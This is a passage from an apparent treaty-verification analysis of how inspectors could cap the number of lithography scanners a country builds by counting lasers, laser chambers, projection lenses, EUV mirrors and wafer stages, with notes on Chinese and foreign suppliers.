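Suppose a country has 20 scanners that each use two chambers a year. After five years, its suppliers have delivered 40 original chambers and 200 replacements. Dividing the total by two chambers per laser gives an upper bound of 120 scanners, which is valid but six times the true number. Deducting the replacements would reduce it to 20, but only if inspectors can account for every worn chamber.

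A worn chamber may still be usable. According to Jiang, a chamber's life ends when its pulse energy starts to become unstable, so an owner who can tolerate uneven exposures could keep using it. Manufacturers also refurbish worn chambers. Gigaphoton's *Next-Generation ArF Excimer Laser, Model GT63A* advertises a "Recycled Chamber Operation System" that lowers running costs. If a refurbished chamber is delivered again, a tally of deliveries counts it twice, so inspectors should count serial numbers instead.

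Frames are a much better unit, since each laser has one and keeps it. But the frame is also the easiest part to make. A firm with two spare chambers, a set of optics and a power supply could put them in an unregistered cabinet. Inspectors who count frames therefore still need to track the parts that are hard to make. The best one to track may be the line-narrowing module, which contains the prisms and grating. A conventional laser has only one, and Jiang reports lifetimes of up to 180 billion pulses, or nearly four years of heavy use. In the example above, each scanner would need one replacement in five years, and the 40 modules delivered would limit the country to 40 scanners instead of 120.

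There is also a small doubt about whether each scanner needs its own laser. Since the laser is idle about three quarters of the time, an engineer could in principle switch one beam between two scanners. This would be awkward, because each scanner would lose speed and the laser would have to work with two control systems. If it worked, k would be one half and the laser limit would double. Inspectors can rule out sharing at declared sites by following the beam tubes, but for an undeclared site they would have to rely on engineering judgement.

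### What chamber deliveries can reveal

The same wear that makes chambers a bad measure of how many scanners exist makes them useful for estimating how many are running. The number of lasers in heavy use is roughly:

chambers used per year × chamber life ÷ (2 × pulses per laser per year)

If a fab declares ten scanners but receives 40 chambers a year, each good for 40 billion pulses, it has enough chambers to supply about 17 lasers. That does not prove it is hiding seven, because it could be stockpiling chambers, some could have failed early, or the ten declared lasers could be firing 80 billion pulses a year each. Inspectors could check by reading the pulse counters on the declared lasers and examining the worn chambers. If the counters show a total of only 480 billion pulses a year and the chambers are worn out, other lasers have been using some of them.

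The estimate depends on how long the chambers last, and no lifetime figure is public for a Chinese laser. If domestic chambers lasted only 10 billion pulses, an honest fab would need nearly ten a year for each busy scanner. An inspectorate would have to get the lifetime from the supplier's test records or from lasers it had watched in operation.

Chamber deliveries can reveal a productive hidden scanner, but probably not one that performs as badly as Raaijmakers expects of the first Chinese immersion machines. A laser that fires 48 billion pulses a year while its scanner exposes 6,000 wafers a day uses about 22,000 pulses per wafer. At that rate, a scanner exposing five wafers an hour for 6,570 hours a year would need only 0.7 billion pulses. Even if it used ten times as many pulses per wafer, because it scanned more slowly at the same repetition rate, a pair of 40-billion-pulse chambers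 would last more than five years.

### Cymer, Gigaphoton and RSLaser

Cymer, based in San Diego, has more than 80% of the market for lithography lasers and more than 90% for immersion, according to Jiang. Its main rival is Gigaphoton, which the Japanese companies Komatsu and Ushio founded in 2000. Tom's Hardware reports that Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American firm Coherent together hold "more than 80%" of the ArF excimer market, which seems lower than Jiang's figure. The two sources may be describing different markets, since Coherent sells mainly to industry, medicine and research.

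ASML has qualified lasers from both leading makers, Cymer's XLR 960ix and Gigaphoton's GT66A, for the same immersion scanner, the NXT:2050i. Cymer also offers its lasers to other equipment makers. Counting the foreign lasers in China would therefore require records from both the United States and Japan.

The main Chinese maker of excimer lasers is Beijing RSLaser. Platonov and Zheng (2021) report in *Deep Dive* that its shareholders include the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the investment company E-Town Capital, both wholly state-owned. They add that the national lithography programme required its members to supply their most advanced products exclusively to SMEE. If that rule had lasted, RSLaser's best lasers would all have gone to SMEE and been easy to trace, but Aishengna has since become a second likely customer.

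Very little is public about what RSLaser has made:

- It shipped China's first high-power domestic excimer laser in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware.
- By June 2021 it had delivered the first domestic 40 W, 4 kHz ArF laser, according to Platonov and Zheng. They contrast it with the 60 W, 6 kHz laser in ASML's NXT:1980Di.
- In July 2026 Tom's Hardware still described a 4 kHz ArF prototype, intended for 90 nm and 65 nm machines, as the state of RSLaser's art.

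None of these accounts gives the number of lasers delivered or the factory's capacity. Jiang works at RSLaser, but the review describes the foreign models in detail and gives no specifications for a Chinese one. It says only that China has made progress but remains well behind.

*Design and implementation of high precision on-line measurement system for pulse parameters*, a Chinese paper from 2024, provides some evidence of a faster laser. It describes a circuit for measuring the energy of each pulse. The designers tested the circuit on a 193 nm ArF source running at 6 kHz, and its readings stayed within 0.56% of a standard energy meter's. The source was probably Chinese, since an imported lithography laser would already have had its own energy monitor. If so, the 4 kHz figure was out of date two years before Tom's Hardware repeated it. But a laser can reach 6 kHz on a test bench and still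 lack the power, linewidth or durability a fab needs, and one test doesn't show that anyone is producing it in quantity.

Inspectors should count a 4 kHz ArF laser as a possible part of an immersion scanner unless its linewidth is clearly too broad. Gigaphoton's GT40A ran at 4 kHz and 45 W, and a 2006 paper that Jiang cites presented it as a source for both dry and immersion lithography. Tom's Hardware considers the 4 kHz laser generations behind what 28 nm immersion requires, which is fair as a commercial judgement. A 40 W laser takes one and a half times as long as a 60 W one to deliver the same dose, but the scanner still works.

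Aishengna would need about 20 lasers for the scanners it plans to build in 2027. RSLaser could supply them if it has moved beyond its published models, but the lasers could also be Japanese or come from older machines. SMEE's own list of systems under full domestic control leaves out the laser even for its simpler dry scanners, which suggests that the supply problem is real. The number of lasers RSLaser makes is therefore not a safe upper bound on the number of scanners built.

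RSLaser seems to be the only Chinese firm that has shipped a lithography excimer laser. Several research institutes, including ones in Shanghai, Hefei and Changchun, have worked on the technology under the same national programme. Most of their earlier work was on KrF lasers and on xenon chloride lasers, which emit at 308 nm. The survey should include the workshop of any institute that can build a working prototype, because it can probably build a few more.

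### Lasers for imported scanners

China's imported scanners need replacement chambers, optics and occasionally whole lasers, and many of these parts are already in the country. Gigaphoton announced new support bases in Dalian and Xiamen, according to Photonics Media's *Gigaphoton Expands with 2 Chinese Support Bases* (2016). China imported roughly 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If their owners kept one spare laser for every 20 machines, they would have nine spares, nearly twice the number of domestic immersion scanners planned for 2026.

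American export policy could increase this stock. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most of its machines in China but cannot use controlled American-origin spare parts. A bill in Congress, still in committee in July 2026, would ban all servicing of immersion machines in China. Chinese fabs therefore have good reason to stockpile Cymer parts while they can and to ask RSLaser for replacements.

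When a domestic laser replaces an imported one on a scanner, inspectors have to account for both. Suppose RSLaser sells ten lasers to a fab, which uses them to replace ten Cymer lasers on its ASML scanners. Inspectors can confirm the installation at the fab and deduct the ten new lasers from the number available for new scanners. But the fab now has ten used Cymer lasers, and inspectors have to add those to the total as salvage unless they see them destroyed. The addition cancels out the deduction, so inspectors who checked only the new lasers would set their limit ten too low.

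Upgrades are a smaller complication in the records. Cymer offered the XLR 960ix's new chamber for its existing immersion lasers, so a laser can contain parts from a later model than the one on its nameplate, and a delivery of the newest chambers doesn't necessarily mean there is a new laser.

### Telling scanner lasers from other excimer lasers

Excimer lasers are also used to harden the silicon in display screens, reshape corneas, drill tiny holes and do research. Counting them all would be useless, and excluding any laser labelled "medical" would make the count easy to cheat, so it is better to identify lithography lasers by their specifications. The table includes figures from Gigaphoton's *4-kHz ArF Excimer Laser for Design Rules of up to 0.10 µm* and *4 kHz KrF Excimer Laser Supporting 50 W Output*, and from two catalogue entries, FindLight's *EX50 KrF Excimer Laser* and Komachine's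 *Excimer laser micro machining system*. The figures for display lasers are typical of the industry.

| Laser | Wavelength | Pulses a second | Pulse energy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography (GT61A) | 193 nm | 6,000 | 10 mJ | 60 W |
| Early ArF lithography | 193 nm | 4,000 | 5 mJ | 20 W |
| KrF lithography (G45K) | 248 nm | 4,000 | about 12 mJ | 50 W |
| Medicine and research (EX50) | 248 nm | up to 1,000 | 50 mJ | 20 W |
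| Micromachining | 248 nm | under 200 | under 100 mJ | under 20 W |
| Display annealing | 308 nm | a few hundred | several hundred mJ or more | hundreds to thousands of watts |

A repetition rate in the thousands of hertz combined with a linewidth below a picometre is a much better sign of a scanner laser than power or wavelength alone. Display lasers are far more powerful than scanner lasers, and eye surgeons commonly use 193 nm light. But a surgeon has no use for such a narrow linewidth, and a manufacturer would not normally pay for the prisms, grating and wavelength controls that produce it. Scanner lasers also need longer-lasting tubes. Komachine lists a tube life of 100 million pulses for the micromachining laser, which an immersion laser at 6 kHz would use up in less than five hours.

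Inspectors comparing lasers by linewidth have to check how each linewidth was measured. Gigaphoton gives 0.35 pm for both the GT61A and its early 4 kHz laser, but the early laser's figure is the width of the spectral peak at half its height, while the GT61A's is the width of the band that contains 95% of the energy. Measured the second way, the early laser's linewidth is 0.85 pm, more than twice the GT61A's.

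Two kinds of laser are harder to distinguish from scanner lasers. The first is the 193 nm ArF laser that toolmakers use to inspect masks for defects, which gives a chip plant a legitimate use for ArF lasers outside scanners. Jiang notes that the linewidth of these lasers cannot be too narrow, because very pure light interferes with itself and spoils the image. The second is a 300 W KrF laser for drilling chip packages. Gigaphoton's *G300K* describes it as a new chamber and power supply on the platform of the G41K, a lithography laser that has sold more than 900 units. A frame from that production line could therefore belong to a scanner or a drill. This affects a count of KrF scanners more than a count of immersion machines, but a Chinese supplier could reuse an ArF platform in the same way.

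### Light sources that avoid the excimer laser

All of this assumes that a 193 nm scanner needs an excimer laser. In March 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences publicised an alternative made entirely from crystals, with no gas chamber. The method, described by the academy's aerospace information institute (AIRCAS, 2025), splits an infrared laser beam in two. Crystals convert one part to 258 nm light and use the other to generate 1,553 nm light. More crystals then combine the two beams into 193 nm light.

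The solid-state laser has a linewidth below 880 MHz, or 0.11 pm at this wavelength, which is narrow enough for lithography, but it produces only 70 milliwatts. The 60 W laser in an NXT:1980Di is more than 850 times as powerful, and Notebookcheck's *Chinese scientists develop solid-state DUV laser for semiconductor lithography* puts industrial excimer lasers at 100 to 120 W. (Notebookcheck also says that they run at 8 to 9 kHz, which looks wrong given that Gigaphoton advertised 6.75 kHz as an advance in 2024.)

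That scanner takes about 13 seconds per wafer at its rated speed. If half of that is exposure time, the crystal laser would need about an hour and a half to deliver the same dose. With 54 immersion exposures per finished wafer, the scanner would complete about 80 wafers a year, assuming it could hold focus and alignment for that long. Commercial production still requires the excimer laser.

A treaty may have to be stricter, because on the same assumptions a scanner could expose five wafers an hour with only about half a watt, eight times the power that the academy has reported. In the slow case of the earlier estimate of chip output, one scanner working at that rate made enough dies for about 3,300 H100-equivalents a year. For someone who wants a few thousand chips and does not care about cost, the crystal laser is therefore closer to being usable than a comparison with 100 W production models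 suggests. Inspectors should probably start registering solid-state 193 nm sources well before they reach one watt.

A hybrid laser is a nearer possibility. Photonics Media's *DUV Laser Design Enhances Lithography Performance* reports that researchers at the academy have replaced the oscillator of an ArF laser with a solid-state source and kept an excimer amplifier. They intended it for interference lithography, which prints patterns by crossing beams and does not use a scanner. If the design were used in scanners, each would still have one laser frame but would need only one discharge chamber and no conventional line-narrowing module. The number of chambers it is safe to assume per laser would fall from two to one, so 240 chambers would be enough for 240 scanners instead of 120.

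EUV scanners don't use excimer lasers, and China has at least two groups working on light sources for them. Lin Nan, who used to work at ASML, leads one that fires a solid-state laser at a target to make a plasma. His group's source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, compared with about 5.5% for a commercially viable source, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology makes the plasma with an electrical discharge and has reached about 100 W of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 W for ASML's production sources. According to TrendForce, a plain discharge overheats and corrodes its electrodes, so the Harbin design uses a laser for some of the initial heating.

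Harbin is within a factor of six of ASML on power alone, much closer than the crystal laser is to an excimer. An EUV scanner also needs mirrors and a vacuum system that are at least as hard to build as the light source. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing is aiming for chips from its machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources think 2030 is more realistic. A treaty meant to last into the 2030s would therefore need a separate register of EUV sources.

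## Counting projection lenses

ASML cannot build scanners faster than Zeiss SMT, a German optics firm, can supply the lenses and mirrors. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists this dependence as a business risk, but it would help a treaty inspector, because the scarcest module limits how many scanners can be completed. Counting lenses also avoids the main problem with counting lasers, which is that their chambers wear out every year or so. But lens makers' records are complicated too, because lenses go back for rework, stay in laboratories or wait months for the rest of the machine, and Chinese optics firms also make them for tools that cannot print advanced chips.

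### How Zeiss makes a lens

EPP Europe's *Bringing miniaturisation beyond the border* describes a lens for a dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93. It has up to 20 elements, the largest more than 30 cm across, and the whole assembly is 1.3 m high and weighs over a tonne. Its aberrations, the departures of the light wave from its ideal shape, average less than 1 nm. (The average is a root mean square, or rms, which gives extra weight to large errors.)

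The lens elements start as blanks of fused silica, a very pure synthetic glass, or calcium fluoride, a crystal that manufacturers grow slowly from a melt. Both let 193 nm light through, while ordinary optical glass absorbs it. Each blank has to be uniform inside, because variations in the material distort the light just as surface errors do.

Grinding gives the element its rough shape, and polishing smooths it. Calcium fluoride is more difficult to work than glass. According to Collier and Pantley, it needs more grinding steps and a finer ground finish. Polishing it longer improves the surface but tends to spoil the overall shape.

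To remove the last errors, technicians knock atoms off the high spots with a beam of ions. They then check the surface with an interferometer, which compares light reflected from the element with light from a reference and reveals height differences far smaller than a wavelength. Kaiser's (2019) slides on Zeiss's EUV mirrors show polishing, ion-beam figuring and measurement as a loop that repeats many times. Zeiss also uses an ion beam half a millimetre wide to correct small lenses.

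The finished surfaces need antireflective coatings. Bare silica reflects nearly 5% of 193 nm light at each surface, so a lens with 20 uncoated elements (40 surfaces) would pass only about 14% of the light.

Assembly takes place in a cleanroom with 3,500 particles per cubic metre of air, compared with 100 million in an ordinary room, according to Zeiss. Workers or robots fit the elements into metal mounts and adjust them to within a fraction of a micrometre. An abstract published by SPIE, the international optics society, describes a machine that centres lens subgroups to better than 0.5 micrometres and measures their height in the mount to within 250 nm.

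Technicians then send light through the complete lens, measure the wavefront and shift or tilt elements to correct it. They return an element to the workshop to fix some errors. In one patented method for lenses that contain a mirror, the maker assembles and adjusts the lens before coating the mirror, then has to take the nearly complete lens apart again to coat it.

Neither Zeiss nor its rivals seem to have published the build time for an immersion lens. The closest figure is for High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of machine. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia, for *Can China build its own ASML?*, that the machine's optical system has about 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce.

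### Is the lens the best unit of count?

Each scanner has exactly one projection lens. An engineer might switch a laser beam between two scanners, but the lens sits between the mask and the wafer and can serve only one machine at a time. The value of k is therefore more certain for lenses than for lasers or stages.

Fabs also seldom replace whole lenses, and commonly run a scanner for more than a decade with its original lens. Individual elements sometimes need replacing, because intense ultraviolet light slowly changes the density of silica and the last element of an immersion lens touches water. No replacement rate is public. If it were 1% a year, China's 180 or so recently imported DUV machines would need about two new lenses a year, while they might use hundreds of laser chambers.

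There is good evidence that lenses are slow to build, but most of it concerns EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that the first new building at Zeiss's main site opened in July 2026, four years after groundbreaking. By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss SMT €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance to secure optics. The warning in ASML's annual report covers lenses and mirrors together and doesn't specify which are in short supply. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML also plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, which it could hardly do if Zeiss couldn't make more immersion lenses.

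Lenses may not be the scarcest module in China either. Lasers are an obvious rival.

A complete scanner lens is a one-tonne barrel of silica elements with a nanometre-scale wavefront error, and it has almost no use except printing chips. The individual elements have other uses. Zeiss makes 193 nm lenses with numerical apertures up to 0.9 and diameters down to 3 mm, and uses similar techniques for elements of 30 to 200 mm. Many of the elements in a scanner lens are 200 to 300 mm across, so the two size ranges meet at 200 mm. A workshop full of large silica elements might therefore be supplying inspection equipment rather than scanners.

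### Telling immersion lenses from the rest

Chinese firms make projection lenses for several kinds of lithography machine. Platonov and Zheng reported in 2021 that SMEE had over 80% of the Chinese market for packaging lithography and nearly 40% of the world market. Each packaging lithography machine needs a projection lens, so a count that included those lenses would be far too high to be useful.

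| Lens | Wavelength | Main material | Could it work in an immersion scanner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and i-line | usually 365 nm or longer | optical glass | No, the glass absorbs 193 nm light |
| KrF | 248 nm | fused silica | No, unless the maker reshapes and recoats the elements |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | fused silica, some calcium fluoride | Perhaps, with a new last element, but without finer resolution |
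| Immersion | 193 nm | the same, usually with curved mirrors | Yes |

Mirrors in a projection lens are a useful clue that it was made for an immersion scanner. Immersion scanners need numerical apertures well above 1, which purely refractive designs, those without mirrors, cannot provide, according to an SPIE abstract on lens design. Zeiss's *History of lithography optics* lists the Starlith 1700i of 2005 as the company's first lithography optics to combine lenses and mirrors. The first immersion scanners had come out a year earlier with lenses adapted from dry ones, so inspectors should not assume that a 193 nm lens without mirrors is only for dry machines. To limit scanners by what they can print, inspectors can measure the aperture.

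Model names identify lenses less reliably than measurements do. In December 2025 a Chinese government contract for SMEE's SSC800/10 set off rumours that the company had sold its 28 nm immersion scanner, the SSA800, but the SSC800/10 is a KrF tool for the 110 nm generation. "SS" probably stands for step-and-scan, according to TrendForce. SMEE's other model names suggest that the third letter indicates the light source (A for ArF, B for i-line, C for KrF) and the number indicates the platform. An analyst who searched lens records for "800" would therefore count i-line and KrF lenses as immersion lenses and set the upper bound needlessly high.

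### Rejects, prototypes and lenses in waiting

Unlike parts in most factories, a lens element that fails inspection is usually polished again rather than scrapped, so its maker may record many failures but discard very few elements. A lens can also pass its final test, come back from the integrator with a fault and pass a second time. Inspectors who add up the passes would count it twice unless they check serial numbers.

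A lens that never meets its lithography target can still be excellent by ordinary optical standards. Opticians generally treat a lens as close to perfect if its wavefront error is below a fourteenth of the wavelength, which is about 14 nm rms at 193 nm. A lithography lens with an error of 5 nm, five times its 1 nm target, would easily meet that standard. It would blur or displace the finest patterns too much for a commercial fab, but it might be good enough for coarser layers.

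Rejected lenses can also supply parts for each other. Suppose a maker has five rejects of the same design, each with one bad element in a different position. It can take one apart, use its good elements to repair the other four, and readjust them. A count that excluded the rejects would then be four too low. A count that treated each reject as a complete lens would be one too high, but still valid as an upper bound.

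Prototype lenses also belong in the opening stock, even if nobody has ever installed them. China's national programme for a dry 90 nm scanner used a lens with an aperture of 0.75, and work on a 1.35 immersion lens began in 2017, so development lenses could have accumulated for years before Aishengna started production. If three laboratories each kept two immersion prototypes, those six lenses would outnumber all the scanners planned for 2026.

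After a lens passes its test, the integrator still has to build a scanner around it. ASML is shortening its build cycle from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to Tom's Hardware. If a Chinese integrator received 20 lenses a year, installed each at the start of assembly and took 22 weeks per machine, about eight lenses would be in unfinished scanners at any time. The integrator would probably take longer. An executive at a Chinese equipment maker told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE lithography machine still did not work properly after a year at a customer's site.

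This delay gives inspectors some warning, since they can see lenses before the scanners exist. It also means that comparing one year's lenses with the same year's scanners is a mistake. Suppose a country makes 12 lenses in 2026 but completes only five scanners, leaving seven lenses unused. If it makes 20 more lenses in 2027, it could complete 27 scanners that year.

### Zeiss and the Chinese lens makers

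Zeiss SMT makes its lithography optics at Oberkochen, where it employs more than 2,700 people, and at Wetzlar, which has produced DUV optics for more than 20 years, according to Zeiss. Zeiss (2024) says a new factory in Wetzlar will have about 150 staff and 12,000 square metres of production space. ASML paid Zeiss SMT and its subsidiaries €4.41 billion in 2025. That total covers EUV mirrors, illuminators and much else, so it can't be converted into a number of lenses. But the two firms have an exclusive arrangement, so Zeiss's lens deliveries should closely match ASML's scanners and spares.

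Nikon and Canon make their own projection lenses. If any of Aishengna's lenses or finished lens elements come from Japan, inspectors would need Japanese records too.

Beijing Guowang Optics (also called Gopptix) is probably the most important Chinese maker of projection lenses. In 2021 it expected to finish a plant for immersion optics by September 2023, according to a recruitment notice found by Platonov and Zheng. A user of the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* has since reported that the plant is finished and operating, and posted an extract from a project document. The extract lists a capacity of 20 exposure optical systems a year for immersion, dry ArF, KrF and i-line scanners combined. The plant has 700 staff, who work one eight-hour shift a day, 300 days a year.

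An anonymous post is weak evidence, but this one's details are specific and plausible. Its figures work out to 84,000 working hours per optical system, or a year's work for 35 people, although the 700 people presumably include researchers and managers. An "exposure optical system" is probably a projection lens plus the illuminator that shapes the laser beam.

The 20 or so immersion scanners that Aishengna plans for 2027 would take Guowang's entire stated capacity and leave nothing for SMEE's KrF and i-line scanners. Guowang may have a stock of lenses, a second supplier may exist, or the scanner plan may be too ambitious. Guowang could also add shifts. Three a day would give 60 systems a year if output rose in proportion, but it might not, because some machines may already run overnight. The figure of 20 is based on how the owners intended to run the plant, so inspectors should not use it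 as an upper bound.

Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also have the relevant skills. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics has long worked on projection optics, and Reuters has linked it to the national EUV project, according to the AI Futures Project. The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics supplies SMEE with gratings. Another SMEE supplier, Changchun UP Optotech, said before 2021 that it had not taken part in the latest scanner project. Inspectors would need to visit all of them, if only to look for prototypes.

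Several listed companies make individual elements. Castech, in Fuzhou, is best known for laser crystals but also sells precision optics. Maolai, in Nanjing, has supplied elements for i-line projection lenses and is expanding into elements and lenses for 248 nm and 193 nm. It issued bonds in November 2025 to raise 562.5 million yuan for this expansion. By the end of the year it had spent only 8.76 million and put 453 million into cash management, according to its disclosure, 茂莱光学 (2026). The bond money is therefore unlikely to have added much to lens supply in 2026.

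Unlike Guowang or Aishengna, Maolai publishes audited accounts, but they report values in yuan rather than numbers of lenses. 茂莱光学's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, gives a net profit of 46.3 million yuan, and a separate notice, *关于公司2025年度计提资产减值准备的公告* (2026), records an inventory write-down of 33.6 million yuan. The written-down inventory could be a few large lenses or thousands of small elements. A write-down lowers the recorded value of goods without removing them, so inspectors who treated it as scrap would subtract elements that may still be in stock.

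### Checking the records one step upstream

A lens maker that hides a lens also has to account for the materials and machine time that went into it. If another company supplied the blanks, the lens maker's false records have to match that company's sales.

Counting silica blanks gives only a loose upper limit on the number of lenses. Suppose a lens maker has bought 600 large blanks. At 20 per lens, they would be enough for 30 lenses, but if a simpler design needs only 15, the safe limit is 40. Some blanks will have cracked or gone into other equipment, but inspectors can deduct those only with proof. It may be better to count just the largest blanks, because each lens has few elements more than 30 cm across and few other products need silica of that size and quality.

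Calcium fluoride is of limited use for counting projection lenses. Designers use it partly because its refraction varies with wavelength differently from silica's, so combining the two materials helps bring different wavelengths to the same focus. With a very narrow laser line, they can make a lens almost entirely of silica, so the lowest safe assumption may be zero fluoride elements per lens. The crystal is also used in laser windows and prisms. China's supply is growing too. In January 2026, Shanghai Desioptoe began building a 500 million yuan fluoride crystal plant in Nantong, according to the Nantong government's *Desioptoe breaks ground on Phase II of key project in Haimen* (2026).

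Ion-beam machines log their operating hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a lens's 40 surfaces needs three runs of ten hours. One lens then takes 1,200 hours, and a declared output of 28 lenses takes 33,600. If the logs show 48,000 hours, the maker had time for 40 lenses, and inspectors should ask about the difference. The extra hours may have an innocent explanation, since difficult surfaces need extra runs and institutes use the same machines for telescope and satellite optics. A maker could also produce more lenses than the hours suggest by skipping runs and accepting poorer surfaces. Machine hours are therefore useful for finding discrepancies, but they don't set a strict upper limit on the number of lenses.

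The best place to check is probably the interferometer that tests the complete lens. Every lens must be tested on one, usually several times, and a lens plant needs only a few of these instruments. Each test produces a map of the remaining wavefront errors, which inspectors could compare with measurements from inside finished scanners, many of which have their own wavefront sensor. Heating and later adjustments change the map, so it would not identify a lens perfectly, but it would be much harder to forge than a serial number plate. Cameras on the test stand would also reveal lenses missing from the ledger, unless the maker had a second stand elsewhere.

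These checks are less reliable if one authority controls all the records. Guowang, the academy's institutes and Aishengna all belong to the same national effort, and a government that ordered one to falsify its books could order the others to do the same. Physical items such as the blanks, machine logs and wavefront maps would then be better evidence than agreement between ledgers.

### Mirrors for EUV scanners

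ASML's main EUV models have six mirrors instead of a projection lens (Zeiss SMT, 2012). Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light at best, so about 12% gets through all six. The tolerances are far tighter than for a lens. Errors in the mirrors' shape fell from 350 picometres rms in an early research tool to 90 in the NXE:3300. For newer mirrors, Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) report a roughness of 47 to 61 picometres after polishing. Zeiss calculates that if such a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high.

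Inspectors could count complete sets of projection optics, as they would count lenses. If they have to count loose mirrors, they should record which position each one fits, because the six mirrors in a set have different shapes. A country with 9, 8, 11, 7, 10 and 9 mirrors for the six positions can equip only seven scanners, because it has only seven mirrors for the fourth position. If the records show only the total of 54, the safe figure is nine scanners, which assumes the mirrors are spread evenly across the positions. That figure rises to 13 if a cruder four-mirror design, like that of one early American research machine, would be good enough.

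The count should exclude some EUV mirrors. The collector, which gathers light next to the hot plasma, gets dirty and needs regular replacement, so counting collectors has the same drawback as counting laser chambers. Research tools that expose a tiny area use much smaller optics, which firms other than Zeiss can make. The American company Zygo, for example, took on developing a new projection module for one such tool.

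For High-NA machines, the test equipment may be easier to monitor than the mirrors. The mirrors are polished and measured repeatedly until they meet the specification (Bihr, 2022). Zeiss measures them in a vacuum chamber that is 5 by 10 metres and weighs more than 150 tonnes, according to Tom's Hardware. A country making smaller mirrors for its first EUV scanners would not need anything so large, but it would still need to measure them to a fraction of a nanometre.

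China is working on the optics and their materials. In 2017, its institutes began designing projection systems with the same apertures as ASML's two EUV generations. More recently, the quartz glass company Feilihua planned a small line with ten pieces of equipment to develop glass that barely expands when heated, according to a document in the same forum thread. China's EUV prototype reportedly contains Nikon and Canon parts as well as the salvaged ASML ones. Until Chinese firms make their own mirrors in quantity, inspectors would learn more about how many EUV scanners there are by tracing imported and second-hand optics than by checking Guowang's production records.

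## Counting wafer stages

A scanner has one lens and normally one laser, but it can have one or two wafer stages. The same number of stages could therefore supply twice as many single-stage scanners as two-stage ones. Stages are also harder to trace than lenses, because similar ones go into many other machines and a scanner's integrator may build its own stages.

### How a stage moves and measures

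A stage has to start, stop and reverse about a hundred times per wafer. Older stages use linear motors, in which current through a row of coils pushes against a row of magnets to drive the stage along a straight track. Moving in two directions requires two sets of tracks, one riding on the other. A film of compressed air a few micrometres thick, called an air bearing, keeps the moving parts from rubbing.

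A planar motor needs no tracks. In the usual design, the stage carries coils above a flat base covered with magnets. The controller varies the current in each coil to push the stage in any direction, tilt it or lift it clear of the base, so that it floats on a magnetic field. The stage can accelerate harder because it has no heavy beams to drag along. According to Zhu (2025), in *Breakthrough path of high-end equipment manufacturing driven by independent innovation*, the Tsinghua University team behind China's best-known stages built a reduced-scale model with linear motors and air bearings in 2008, then switched to building stages with planar motors because ASML had already done so.

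Early twin-stage scanners measured position with interferometers. A laser beam bounces off a mirror on the side of the stage, and the instrument counts light waves as the distance changes. The beam may cross 30 cm of air, and warming that air by a hundredth of a degree changes the reading by roughly 3 nm, a serious error in a machine that must align layers to within 2.5 nm or better. A grid encoder avoids most of this error because sensors on the stage read a fine two-dimensional grating on a plate only a centimetre or two away. Over that distance, the same warming changes the reading by at most about 0.2 nm. Zhu dates ASML's adoption of grids to 2009.

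The controller in ASML's High-NA EUV machines checks and corrects the position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia. At that rate, a wafer moving at 0.8 metres a second travels 40 micrometres between checks.

### One stage or two

A scanner has to map each wafer before exposing it. *A Speedy Machine for Wafer Makers* (Design News, 2003) describes how one side of ASML's Twinscan machines builds a three-dimensional map of a wafer's surface while the other side exposes a different wafer. The stages then swap places. According to the company history *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021), ASML shipped the first of these machines in 2001, and each has two complete wafer table modules.

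Twin stages raise output by about 35%, according to an estimate in ITHome's *我国前道光刻装备自主化阶段性成果，上海微电子新一代光刻机模型亮相*. A scanner that handles 100 wafers an hour with two stages would therefore handle about 74 with one. Someone building a hidden scanner could easily accept that loss, though a commercial chipmaker would be very reluctant to. One-stage immersion scanners are also a proven design. Nikon's carry wafers on a single stage, beside a smaller one that holds only calibration sensors. The safe value of k is therefore one, even if all the scanners a country declares have two stages.

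Inspectors also have to know what a supplier means by "a stage". Chinese documents often call a pair of wafer stages a 双工件台 ("double workpiece table"), which a supplier could enter in a ledger as one item or two. A supplier that has delivered 30 pairs could therefore list either 30 stages or 60.

| Ledger entry | How inspectors read it | Limit if k = 2 | Limit if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 pairs (correct) | 30 | 60 |
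| 30 | 30 single stages (wrong) | 15 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 single stages (correct) | 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 pairs (wrong) | 60 | 120 |

Mistaking single stages for pairs makes the limit too high to be useful. The opposite mistake is worse, because the country could have built twice as many scanners as the supposed maximum. Translation adds to the risk. Global Times, in English, describes SMEE's new dry platform as having "high-speed dual wafer and reticle stages", which could mean that each machine has two stages for the mask (also called the reticle). In the Chinese wording carried by ITHome, only the wafer stage is double.

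Inspectors can avoid this problem by counting bases. A scanner's two stages share one base, so each scanner has one base (k = 1) whether it has one stage or two. Anyone who split a pair of stages between two scanners would need a second base and a second measuring system. Some makers could probably build those, but they are large, specialised items that inspectors could look for.

### Stages in other machines

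Motion systems for other equipment were the largest source of revenue for U-Precision, the main Chinese maker of scanner stages, according to Finet (2021). Its customers used them to expose circuit boards, inspect display panels and look for defects on wafers. YiNGUAN Semiconductor, a stage maker in Shanghai, serves similar markets. Its *LST190 Stacked XYT Stage* lists uses in measuring thin films and line widths, scribing wafers and heating them with lasers. The company that SMEE spun off in 2025 sells packaging lithography machines, laser annealers and wafer inspection tools, according to World Journal's *中國國產曝光機跨大步 獲客戶驗證 奪大筆訂單*, and all of these need stages too.

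Scanner stages and other precision stages overlap in technology as well as in market. YiNGUAN Semiconductor's *HS1000 METIS Multi-axis Motion System* describes a stage with air bearings and magnetic support for its vertical axis, as a scanner stage might have. But YiNGUAN promises only sub-micrometre flatness and straightness, and a scanner needs to control position to within nanometres while moving fast.

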